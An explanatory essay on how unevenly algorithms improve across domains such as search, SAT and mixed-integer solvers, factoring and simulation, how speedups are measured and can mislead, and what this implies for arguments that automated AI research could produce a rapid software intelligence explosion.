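# How unevenly algorithms improve across domains, and what that implies for rapid AI self-improvement

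## What algorithmic progress is and why its spread matters

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow to answer a question. Most questions can be answered by several algorithms, and some take far fewer steps than others. Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the computation needed to reach a fixed result that comes from better methods rather than better hardware. It has let the same machines do more in fields as different as delivery scheduling, chess and the training of language models. The gains have ranged from nothing on some problems to many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on others.

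The history of these gains interests people outside computer science because AI systems are software. If such systems learn to improve the software they run on, past algorithmic progress is some guide to how quickly and evenly AI might improve. Grace (2013) collected the record in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for this reason, writing that once the most capable minds are programs, their intelligence can grow as fast as the underlying algorithms can improve.

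### One search, two methods

Suppose someone wants to find one person's telephone number in a list of a million names and numbers. If the names are in no particular order, a program has to check them one by one from the top. If the name is last or missing, this takes 1,000,000 comparisons.

If the list is in alphabetical order, the program can start in the middle. Comparing the name with the middle entry shows which half it must be in, so the program drops the other half and repeats this with the rest. A million entries become 500,000, then 250,000, then 125,000. After about 20 comparisons there is nothing left to check, because doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576.

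This small example illustrates most of the field's terms. Compute is the amount of calculation used, measured here in comparisons, though engineers usually count arithmetic operations. The speedup is the old running time or compute divided by the new for the same task, which here is 1,000,000 divided by 20, or 50,000. An instance is one concrete problem given to a program, such as one particular list and one particular name. An algorithm family is a group of algorithms that solve the same underlying problem, as reading through the list and repeatedly halving it do.

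A solver applies the same idea as a name lookup to harder problems. It is a general program that takes any instance of a problem class, such as any company's delivery schedule, and searches for an answer. Researchers compare this year's solver with last year's by running both on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the results.

The figure of 50,000 assumes that the names are already in order. Sorting a million entries takes roughly 20 million comparisons, so for a single lookup, sorting and halving takes about twenty times as many comparisons as reading straight through. Sorting first saves work only after twenty or so long searches. A speedup always applies to a specific task, and finding a name in a sorted list is a different task from finding one in an unsorted list.

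### Hardware, algorithms and effective compute

A chip that does twice as many comparisons per second makes both searches twice as fast, so hardware alone could eventually match the gain from halving. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy 50,000 times as much compute after about 27 years.

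The two kinds of progress also differ in how widely they apply. A faster general-purpose chip speeds up nearly everything that runs on it, though specialized chips favor some calculations over others. A better algorithm speeds up the particular problem it solves. Suppose the list also gives each person's age, and the task is to add up all the ages. Any program must read all million entries, because leaving one out could make the total wrong. A faster chip still speeds up the addition, but neither halving nor any other method can finish it in 20 steps.

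AI researchers often combine both kinds of progress into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A company with 100 machines and a new method that needs a third as much computation has the effective compute of 300 machines running the old method. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute in AI by multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending on chips and 3 for better algorithms. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10 and describe as conservative and quite uncertain.

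This measure is convenient, but it treats hardware and algorithmic gains as interchangeable. The 100 physical machines can move from one job to another, whereas the factor of three holds for the task it was measured on and may be larger, smaller or absent elsewhere. Anyone who says "ten times more effective compute" without naming a task is assuming that the algorithmic part of the gain spreads evenly.

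### The self-improvement argument

Alan Turing in 1951 and the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s already speculated about machines that would design better machines. A current version comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose many co-authors include academics and staff of the leading AI companies. In plain words the argument has five steps:

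1. AI systems do AI research. They write the code, run the experiments and propose the changes that human researchers would otherwise have to produce.
2. This research improves AI software, which includes the training methods, the data and the code behind the next system.
3. Better software gives the company more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips.
4. The enlarged workforce goes back to doing AI research, and the loop repeats.
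5. The gains reach many abilities, and not only those that are useful for AI research.

The third step can happen in two ways. A new method may halve the calculation needed to run an existing system, so the same chips can run twice as many copies. Or it may cut the calculation needed to train a system to a given level, so the company can train a more capable one with the chips it has. Chan and colleagues treat both as proportional growth in the research workforce, though they call this "potentially questionable" for the training route, since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

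Their estimate of the potential AI workforce shows why the step matters so much. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Today's leading companies employ researchers in the thousands. The calculation assumes AI systems that work at expert level and need no more computing power than present ones, so it describes what the chips could support once the first step is complete.

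Improvements tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the fourth step leads to acceleration only if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh this. The fifth step does not follow from the other four. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can make an attempt, check it and learn from the result within moments. Chan and colleagues point out that advances in fields such as biology might have to wait for slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the physical world, and that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general.

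The takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers on the subject disagree about how fast and how broad it would be, which are separate questions. AI systems might improve greatly in a few fields within months while changing little elsewhere, or they might improve in all fields over decades.

In a software intelligence explosion, one possible route to a fast takeoff, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, with hardware held fixed. Computing already has feedback loops, since engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools. Software gets separate attention mainly because its loop has less delay and because AI might take over more of the work. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost as soon as it exists, while a new chip design has to pass through factories, and adding capacity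 typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. Chip-design tools also only help human engineers, whereas the argument concerns systems that replace human researchers in more and more of their tasks.

The first step is partly under way. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under the direction of people who set the priorities and judge the results. Chan and colleagues note that the share of Anthropic's research and development work done by AI systems largely on their own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an outside assessment by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks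 at about twice their earlier pace (range 1.1 to 2.9 times) and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

### Three kinds of unevenness

Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably take between six months and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long too. Grace cautioned that future progress might be faster than in the past, because AI researchers could be more productive than human ones and would probably attract more money. The inference also requires a typical rate of improvement. Where rates differ widely, a forecaster has to specify which algorithms the rate describes, on which inputs and at what size.

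Unevenness is most visible between problem classes. A better method improved looking up a name by a factor of 50,000, but adding up the ages did not improve at all. Similarly, the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by about 9-fold to 900-fold per year depending on the task, partly because hardware became cheaper. Such differences directly affect the fifth step, the spread of gains to many abilities.

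They also bear on the second, because AI research consists of different kinds of tasks: choosing a question, writing code, running experiments, finding out why a run failed and interpreting the results. OpenAI found that its researchers' use of AI agents grew in every category of research work during 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

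The gain from a better algorithm can vary just as much between instances of a single problem class. If a name is first in a sorted list of a million, reading from the top finds it in one comparison, while repeatedly halving the list takes about 20. If the name is last, halving is 50,000 times faster. An average over many lookups doesn't show this difference. In contests between logic solvers, Grace found that modest yearly gains overall came from widely varying improvements on particular problems.

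This matters most at the third step of the self-improvement argument. A new method might make an AI system three times cheaper to run on average, with all of the saving on short, routine requests. If long, tangled debugging jobs are the bottleneck in research, the method has not effectively tripled the company's research workforce. Conversely, a method with a small average gain may solve the few hard cases that were delaying everything else.

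The remaining kind of unevenness is between small and large scales. The advantage of halving over reading through depends on the length of the list:

| Entries in the list | Reading through, at most | Halving, at most | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 30 | about 33 million |

This is a scale-dependent gain, meaning that the speedup grows with the size of the problem or the compute used. Large instances are often hard, so variation by scale and variation by instance overlap. They are still distinct, because searching a list for its first name and searching it for its last are very different instances of the same size.

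Scale-dependent methods, which help mainly in large computations, are most useful to developers whose computing power keeps growing. That is a problem for a self-improvement loop that runs on fixed hardware. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appears to be scale-dependent in this way, with large benefits at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. AI companies made their past algorithmic gains while rapidly adding chips, and Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent software progress may have come from the extra hardware, or been possible only because of it. If so, historical figures overstate how much research would achieve once the supply of chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues also name factors that could make the figures too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run.

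## How a speedup is measured and how the measure can mislead

Programs and machines have usually improved together. If a task took an hour in 1995 and takes a second today, the difference alone doesn't show how much of the speedup came from better programs. To separate the two, researchers have to hold something constant. They can fix the result and compare the compute needed, fix the compute and compare the results, or run old and new programs on both old and new machines.

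### Three designs

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the arithmetic operations needed to train image-recognition networks to a fixed accuracy. They set the target using their copy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, which put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. The most efficient network of 2019 reached that accuracy with 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The count excludes hardware improvements, because a faster chip performs the same operations in less time.

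Measuring a speedup in dollars mixes algorithmic progress with other savings. For one accuracy target, Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to train a model fell tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost 184-fold. The larger figure also reflects cheaper chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of each chip.

This design covers only results that the old method could reach. If a new network does something that AlexNet could not do with any practical amount of compute, there is no earlier compute figure to compare against. Hernandez and Brown suspect that new abilities like this make up more of AI's progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

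Comparing programs on the same amount of compute shows what new abilities better algorithms bring. Some chess rating lists are based on games between programs with equivalent hardware and thinking time, and contests for logic solvers give each program the same machine and time limit. These comparisons isolate what a better method adds for a given amount of compute, but their results are often in rating points, percentages or problems solved. Converting these into a speedup requires further assumptions.

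Equal steps on such a scale may not be equal achievements. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The first step cuts errors 500-fold, while the second cuts them by less than half. Simulations have a similar problem. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2004), the computation needed for many simulations of electrons in matter grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a thousandfold increase in computing power allows only ten times as many atoms. Progress looks much smaller when measured in atoms than in operations, and the choice of unit can also affect whether it seems to be speeding up or slowing down. For forecasts of self-improvement, Grace suggests measuring output in the same unit as input.

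A crossed comparison runs the old and the new program on both the old and the new machine. Suppose the running times are as follows:

| | Old machine | New machine | Hardware speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 s | 100 s | 10 |
| New program | 50 s | 2 s | 25 |
| Software speedup | 20 | 50 | |

Suppose an old program takes 1,000 seconds on an old machine and 100 seconds on a new one. A new program takes 50 seconds on the old machine and 2 seconds on the new one, perhaps because it keeps a large table in memory that the old machine has no room for. The new program is then 20 times faster on the old machine and 50 times faster on the new one. Both figures are correct, but a test on a single machine would find only one of them. Multiplying the 10-fold hardware gain for the old program by the 20-fold software gain on the old machine gives 200, but the full improvement from 1,000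 seconds to 2 is 500-fold. A calculation of effective compute that multiplies two separately measured gains can miss the remaining factor of 2.5, which comes from running the new program on the new machine.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) used two corners of this design. (SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem that logic solvers work on.) It ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and three from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer, with 900 seconds for each problem. This comparison shows which change helped more on the chosen problems. In the table above, it would favor software, with a time of 50 seconds against 100 for hardware. It can't show whether the two gains depend on each other, because that takes all four corners. The authors also looked for problems that were not entirely out of reach for the old solvers or the old machine, which leaves out cases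 where the new solvers might be furthest ahead. They warn that a practical comparison "can rarely be comprehensive and complete."

Often nobody has run any of these tests. In those cases, Grace estimated how much of the total improvement faster hardware would explain and credited software with the rest. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore causes an equal and opposite error in the software estimate.

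### One set of runs, many headlines

Even a well-controlled test produces a list of speedups, one per instance, and somebody has to condense the list into a number. Take an old and a new program on the same machine:

| Instance | Old program | New program | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 s | 600 s | 1 |
| B | 100 s | 50 s | 2 |
| C | 300 s | 30 s | 10 |
| D | 2,000 s | 2 s | 1,000 |
| E | never finishes | 100 s | undefined |

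Leaving out E for now, the arithmetic mean of the other four speedups is (1 + 2 + 10 + 1,000) / 4, or about 253. The geometric mean, the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 10 × 1,000, is about 12. In total, the old program takes 3,000 seconds and the new one takes 682, a ratio of 4.4. The arithmetic mean is large because of D alone. The ratio of total times is small because the new program spends 600 of its 682 seconds on A, which it runs no faster than the old one did.

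Averaging the inverse ratios gives yet another answer. The new program needs 100%, 50%, 10% and 0.1% of the old program's time, or 40% on average, which corresponds to a speedup of 2.5, whereas averaging the speedups directly gives 253. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook passage on computer performance, gives an example with two computers. The arithmetic mean of the ratios makes computer A appear 5.05 times faster than B if A is the reference, and B appear 5.05 times faster than A if B is the reference.

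The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because inverting every ratio also inverts the mean. But it does not necessarily reflect how long the programs take to run, and for this reason Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, called it "consistently wrong". In Smith's example, one computer runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds and another runs them in 10 and 100. The two computers have the same geometric mean, although the first needs 1,001 seconds to finish both programs and the second needs 110. Smith argued that the right measure is total time, weighted by how often each program is run.

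Grace rejected total time for the logic-solver contests because the instances ranged over about six orders of magnitude in difficulty, so the total would mostly have reflected the slowest few. Grace instead divided the new time on each instance by the old time and averaged the ratios, the method that gives 2.5 for A to D. This method understates progress because it gives too much weight to instances that the old solvers happened to finish unusually quickly.

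The two positions are compatible because they concern different collections of instances. Smith assumed a benchmark that mirrors the jobs a computer actually runs. A company that solves A to D every night should care that the whole batch now finishes 4.4 times faster. When contest organizers pick problems of every difficulty, the total time over their list doesn't measure anyone's actual workload.

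Instance E brings in the time limit. A common practice is to stop a run at the limit and record the limit as its running time. The headline then moves with the limit, even though neither program has changed:

| Time limit | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ratio of total times | Grace's equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 s | 105 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 s | 223 | 18 | 17 | 3.1 |
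| 100,000 s | 403 | 29 | 132 | 3.1 |

A limit of 1,000 seconds also cuts short the old program's run on D. At 100,000 seconds, the ratio of total times depends almost entirely on E, and raising the limit further would increase the ratio without bound. The equally weighted average hardly changes, but only because further improvement on an instance barely affects it once that instance takes 1% of its old time.

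Dropping unfinished runs doesn't solve the problem, because the mean then depends on the time limit. A limit of 1,000 seconds would exclude both D and E, leaving an arithmetic mean speedup of 4.3. A limit of 10,000 seconds would exclude only E and raise the mean to 253.

The same difficulty affects published figures. Hernandez and Brown discuss a benchmark for optimization solvers in which any run that reached 30,000 seconds counted as 30,000. Older, weaker solvers probably hit this limit more often, which would have made them look better than they were. Hernandez and Brown considered the resulting speedup conservative and expected it to be sensitive to the limit. The same problem appears in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), which reports average gains with very high variance. Koch and colleagues write that these gains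 considerably understate algorithmic progress, because new solvers finish within seconds many instances that the old ones could not solve.

A small change in the target accuracy can change the measured speedup by almost a third. AlexNet needed 90 passes through its training images to reach 79.1% accuracy, but it had already reached 78.8% after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped there, the gain since 2012 would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The measured speedup also depends on the training recipe. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for reducing the size of training steps, the measured efficiency of later networks often rose two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

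Estimates for language models disagree in a similar way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that imply a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year, while *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* contains estimates of 16- to 26-fold a year at some levels of ability.

A usable claim about the two programs above would therefore have to include the test conditions: "on these five instances, solved to completion on the same machine, with unfinished runs counted as 10,000 seconds, the new program needs a seventeenth of the total time." Without those conditions, "17 times faster" could describe many different experiments.

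### Grace's survey of six domains

Grace faced all of these choices when comparing logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, optimization solvers and machine learning. The 2013 study surveyed existing records, including contest results, rating lists, tables of records and conference talks. Grace called it "a collection of first glances" at areas where improvement was easy to measure. Most of the data concern outputs, such as solving times. Grace found little on inputs, such as how many people had worked on a problem and for how long, so the survey gives little evidence of how much progress a given amount of research produces.

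*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) estimated that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. The comparison makes most sense in doublings. If hardware doubled in speed ten times, about a thousandfold gain, algorithms would have added five to ten doublings, or a factor of 32 to about 1,000. The research group AI Impacts, in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), repeated the estimate "with low confidence" and noted that nobody had updated its supporting points since 2013.

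Algorithms contributed roughly as much as hardware in chess, Go and the physics simulations, but the range is also not an average over all six domains. Logic solvers in contests took only about a tenth less time each year, while some optimization solvers doubled in speed every year. Grace could not tell how much of the gain in factoring came from hardware, and reported progress in machine learning mainly as changes in accuracy.

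Grace gave reasons to suspect that even these figures were too high. People notice and write about algorithms that improve quickly, so a search for data on progress tends to find the successes. Developers also work toward whatever the benchmarks measure. A speech recognizer's accuracy under set conditions is easy to track, but users may care more about the variety of conditions in which it works, and that may improve more slowly.

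Grace preferred contests to retrospectives. Contest organizers choose the problems before they know how the next generation of programs will do. Someone who looks back can pick the problems on which progress was greatest, whether on purpose or because those are the ones people remember. The logic-solver data support this concern, as retrospective collections showed significantly faster progress than the contests. Contest entrants may tune their programs to published problems, but new problems each year largely remove that advantage. Authors may also have a financial interest in the result. Hernandez and Brown note that the person who designed and analyzed the optimization benchmark with the 30,000-second limit headed a company that sells such solvers.

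Selection of this kind may explain bolder claims about algorithmic progress. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) opens by noting that people have made such claims. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes one from the US president's science advisers, who wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. That may well be true of particular problems, but Grace's survey does not support it as a general rule.

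### Two weak cases: factoring and physics simulation

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, as 7 × 13 gives 91. Some widely used encryption depends on this being very hard for numbers with hundreds of digits. Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year. A revised account, AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring*, gives about 4.5 digits a year since 1970, and about 6 a year between 1988 and 2009, when the record reached 232 digits.

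The teams also used far more computation over time, so better algorithms alone don't explain this steady climb. The CPU time behind each record, adjusted for processor speed, rose about ten-thousand-fold in two decades. The 232-digit record took the equivalent of almost 2,000 years on a single processor core. Because both the result and the compute changed, the records fit none of the three designs. AI Impacts estimates that computing power per dollar rose even more over the same period, about 100,000-fold, and concludes that the trend shows roughly how large a number a fixed sum of money could factor, a measure that combines better methods with cheaper machines.

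Separating them requires knowing how much extra work each digit takes. In timings that a reader posted below the AI Impacts page, one method running on one processor core took 26 seconds for a 70-digit number and 764 seconds for an 88-digit number, so 18 more digits meant about 30 times the work. That ratio changes with the method and the size of the number, and Grace found no dependable rule for the whole period. Better algorithms surely helped, but the records alone aren't enough to calculate a speedup.

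In physics, spin models represent a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows that influence their neighbors, and physicists estimate the grid's behavior by random sampling. According to the U.S. Department of Energy volume on simulation, faster computers alone would have sped up this work by a factor of a thousand between 1970 and 1995, and better theory and algorithms contributed a further factor of ten million.

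The volume argues for funding. Its executive summary calls for "major, new, carefully balanced investments", including algorithm research, and the passage on spin models mentions a new program that pays mathematicians and nanoscience modelers to work together. Its contributors had good reason to choose an example in which mathematics had helped. They also give the figure without a grid size, a required accuracy or a list of the programs compared. These details probably matter a great deal, because the same chapter credits newer sampling methods with exceptional speed on systems that are slow to reach equilibrium. The gain could be much smaller on a system that reaches equilibrium quickly.

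The factor of ten million may still be accurate for the simulations it describes. Grace would treat such a figure as optimistic evidence of how fast progress can be at the high end. The same volume has a chart of magnetic-fusion simulations, also probably selected to show progress, in which algorithms and hardware contribute about equally.

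## Optimization solvers: large average gains, concentrated in hard instances

Optimization solvers offer firmer evidence than factoring records or physics simulations, because many old versions still run and researchers can time them against new ones on the same machine. Companies use these programs to schedule aircraft, plan deliveries and operate power grids, so vendors have competed for decades to make them faster.

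### Linear and mixed-integer programs

Suppose a workshop makes tables and cabinets and wants to earn as much as possible this week:

| | Carpentry | Painting | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table | 3 hours | 1 hour | $500 |
| One cabinet | 2 hours | 2 hours | $400 |
| Hours available | 12 | 6 | |

This is a linear program, a problem of choosing quantities to maximize or minimize a total within given limits, where each quantity affects the total and the limits in fixed proportion. The best answer here is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, which uses every hour and earns $2,100.

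A mixed-integer program also requires some or all of the quantities to be whole numbers. The workshop can't sell half a cabinet, and leaving out the half cabinet reduces the profit to $1,900. The best whole-number plan is to make 4 tables and no cabinets, which earns $2,000, but it doesn't come from rounding the fractional plan. With two products, anyone can check all the plans by hand. With 100 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 10^30 combinations, and no known method is fast on every instance.

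Solvers use two classic methods for linear programs. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges of the set of allowed plans, while interior-point methods cut through its interior. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither is faster on all problems, so most commercial solvers include both.

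### How a mixed-integer solver works

Most mixed-integer solvers use a method called branch-and-cut, which solves many linear programs on the way to one whole-number answer.

The solver starts with presolve, which simplifies the problem. If the workshop also had a rule against making more than ten items, presolve would delete it, because the available hours already prevent that. Presolve can matter a lot even for tiny problems. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives an example that amounts to making x + y as large as possible, where 2x + 2y is at most 1 and both are whole numbers, possibly negative. Since 2x + 2y is even, it can't be more than 0, and presolve can settle the problem at once. Without that observation, the search never ends, because x can keep rising while y falls. A customer's model with this flaw had only 51 variables, but after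 1.4 days and 32 million subproblems the solver had made no progress.

Next the solver drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program, called the linear relaxation. For the workshop, the best plan under the relaxation earns $2,100. No whole-number plan can earn more, so $2,100 is an upper bound.

The relaxation's solution has 1.5 cabinets, so the solver branches into two subproblems, or nodes: one with at most 1 cabinet and one with at least 2. With at least 2, the best plan is 2 tables and 2 cabinets, for $1,800. With at most 1, the relaxation gives 3⅓ tables and 1 cabinet, for about $2,067. A whole-number plan in this branch might still beat $1,800, so the solver branches again on the number of tables. The best plan with at most 3 tables yields $1,900, and the best with at least 4 yields $2,000, which is the optimum. In large problems, the solver avoids most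 of the work by discarding any node whose bound is no better than the best plan found so far.

A cutting plane is an extra limit that removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number plan. Each table or cabinet takes 4 hours of labor in total, and the workshop has 18 hours, enough for 4.5 items, so it can make at most 4 whole ones. With this limit added, the linear relaxation gives 4 tables and no cabinets, and the solver doesn't have to branch.

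Solvers also use heuristics, quick methods such as rounding that look for a good plan without proving it is the best. Finding one early lets the solver discard more nodes.

### General methods and special tricks

Robert Bixby, who developed the commercial solver CPLEX and later co-founded its competitor Gurobi, has estimated how much each part of the solver contributed to its speedup. *1000X MIP Tricks* (Bixby 2012) covers 78 models that CPLEX could not solve before a 1998 release but could solve in under 1,000 seconds afterward. Cutting planes accounted for a 33-fold speedup, presolve for 7.7-fold, better choices of which variable to branch on for 2.7-fold, and heuristics for only 1.1-fold. Heuristics are probably worth more to users who need a good plan but don't need proof that it is the best.

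Multiplying these factors together would be wrong. Koch and colleagues point out that the parts often support each other. For example, one presolve step removes a few variables, which lets another remove more. If researchers switch one part off, the others may also make up some of the loss.

Some cutting planes work on any mixed-integer program, while others work only on problems with a particular structure, such as goods flowing through a network or items chosen within a fixed budget. According to Koch and colleagues, most of the newer methods either exploit such structure or fix a weakness on a particular class of problems.

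The gains from Bixby's tricks can be very uneven. In the workshop, every profit is a multiple of $100, so a bound of $2,067 can be rounded down to $2,000. A solver that detects this and has already found the plan with 4 tables, which the node can't beat, can discard the node immediately. On one benchmark model, detecting that the total had to be a multiple of 0.5 cut the solution time from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.01.

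Another trick stops the solver from searching the same plans in two branches. It applied to 35 of 510 test models. The median gain among the affected models was about 1%, but one model's solve time also fell from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.01 seconds. Bixby says such extreme cases make it hard to quote a mean for a small set of models.

### Twenty years of progress

Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020. Commercial solvers with similar average speeds can differ a thousandfold on a single instance, so a comparison of one product with its successor may largely reflect that product's strengths. They therefore compared two "virtual best" solvers, each defined as the fastest solver in a group on each instance. The old group contains versions of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from 2000 to 2003. The new group contains recent versions of CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, plus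 MOSEK and COPT for linear programs. A virtual best solver is not a real product, since nobody knows in advance which solver will be fastest on an instance, but it represents the best result available at the time.

To isolate the hardware gain, they ran a part of CPLEX that had hardly changed since 2000 on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. The newer machine was about 20 times faster on average. Individual results in this and a second hardware test ranged from about 15 to more than 45 times faster, so even the hardware gain was somewhat uneven.

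Koch and colleagues measured the software gain by running the old and new solvers on the modern machine. Among instances that both could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were on average about 9 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying by the 20-fold hardware speedup gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one. Koch and colleagues count the gain from extra cores as software progress because the old programs could not use them, but a user with only one core would see a smaller speedup.

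The averages conceal a very wide range. Koch and colleagues also timed selected instances with the old solvers on the old machine and the new solvers on the new one:

| Instance | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Time, old | Time, new | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 131 | 24 | 54 s | 1.62 s | 33 |
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 s | 3.50 s | 57 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 |
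| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 1,393 s | 1.49 s | 935 |
| cap6000 | 16,768 | 1 | 268 s | 0.10 s | 2,680 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 |

Most of the 33-fold gain on nw04 came from hardware, since the old and new solvers took about the same time on the modern machine. The last instance went from 32 hours to under 3 seconds, and its new solver found the answer without branching. The largest gains generally came from needing far fewer nodes.

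The most important change, which this range leaves out, is in the 149 of 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark instances that no old solver could solve within 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers finished them in a geometric mean of 104 seconds, and 123 of them took less than ten minutes. Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives a speedup of 830, but Koch and colleagues consider that figure misleading because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. When they included unfinished runs in the average, the benchmark speedup was 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

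More computing time would not have helped the old solvers much. Raising the time limit from 2 to 24 hours let them solve only 14 more of the instances tested, while better methods added at least 149. A calculation of effective compute that treats the new software as 50 times more hardware would miss this difference.

Despite both, five instances from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB remained unsolved when Koch and colleagues published their study. One of them, dano3mip, describes a network of just 24 points, each with two links in and two links out. The task is to choose the links and route traffic so that the busiest link carries as little as possible. Koch and colleagues give a best known value of about 666, while the linear relaxation rules out only values below 576. A team used more than 100,000 processor cores on another unsolved instance and improved the best known solution, but did not prove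 that it was optimal.

### From unsolvable to easy

Koch and colleagues describe the typical life cycle of a problem instance. At first no solver can handle it. Then one does, almost always because of a better algorithm. For some years, better algorithms and faster hardware both steadily reduce the solving time. Once the instance is easy, nearly all further gains come from hardware, because better algorithms can save little more time.

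The paper's example is zib03, a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when it became public in January 2008. In April 2009, CPLEX solved it in 139 days, so the speedup from 2008 to 2009 has no finite value. About ten years later, newer software on a machine with 88 cores solved it in 16.5 hours, 200 times faster than in 2009.

Earlier studies of CPLEX also found that gains were concentrated in hard instances. From the 1997 version to the 2002 version, the geometric mean speedup on 758 mixed-integer models was about 12, but the speedup averaged 528 on models that took the older version more than 27 hours. Achterberg and Wunderling compared versions from 2002 and 2012 on 2,928 models and found a mean speedup of 4.71, with averages of up to 78.6 on models that were hard for the older version.

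Part of this contrast comes from choosing the hard models by the old version's running time. Reordering a model's constraints can greatly change the running time, so the slowest models include some on which the old version was slow by chance. Almost any other version would look better on those. But chance can't explain the whole difference. In the second study, the older version hit the 10,000-second limit on 732 models and the newer one on only 87.

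### A doubling every 13 months?

Hernandez and Brown reported that mixed-integer solvers improved much faster, doubling in speed every 13 months over 21 years. They called it the fastest measured algorithmic progress they knew of in a related field. Their series extends one from Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real-world models. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the models that at least one of the two could solve and calculated the geometric mean speedup. Multiplying these means gave a "projected" improvement of more than 29,000-fold.

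Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of the same versions directly on 1,734 models and found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9, far below the 29,000 obtained by multiplying the speedups of the separate steps. The direct figure is probably too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of a similar collection within its limit of 30,000 seconds. The 29,000 figure is not the average speedup on any fixed collection, because each step was measured on a different set of models.

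The measured gain also depends on which models are tested. Bixby reported a 16.2-fold gain from Gurobi 1.0 to Gurobi 5.0 in 2012, but the 2017 presentation put the gain between the same two versions at 9.3-fold. Bixby's 2012 figures imply that mixed-integer solvers became 92% faster each year, whereas the 50-fold gain in the study by Koch and colleagues implies 22%. The two estimates cover different periods, and the lower one omits every instance that the old solvers could not finish. Both describe real progress, but neither is a universal rate of solver improvement.

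### The 1998 jump and the linear programming stall

Solvers have also improved less smoothly than a steady doubling suggests. The 1998 release of CPLEX was more than ten times faster than the one before it. Bixby attributes this to about thirty years of theory that vendors had hardly used. Researchers had shown in 1983 and 1987 that cutting planes and presolve could solve real-world problems that had seemed intractable, but commercial solvers still relied on the basic methods of the 1970s. For the 1998 release, the CPLEX team tried to include as many of the neglected ideas as possible.

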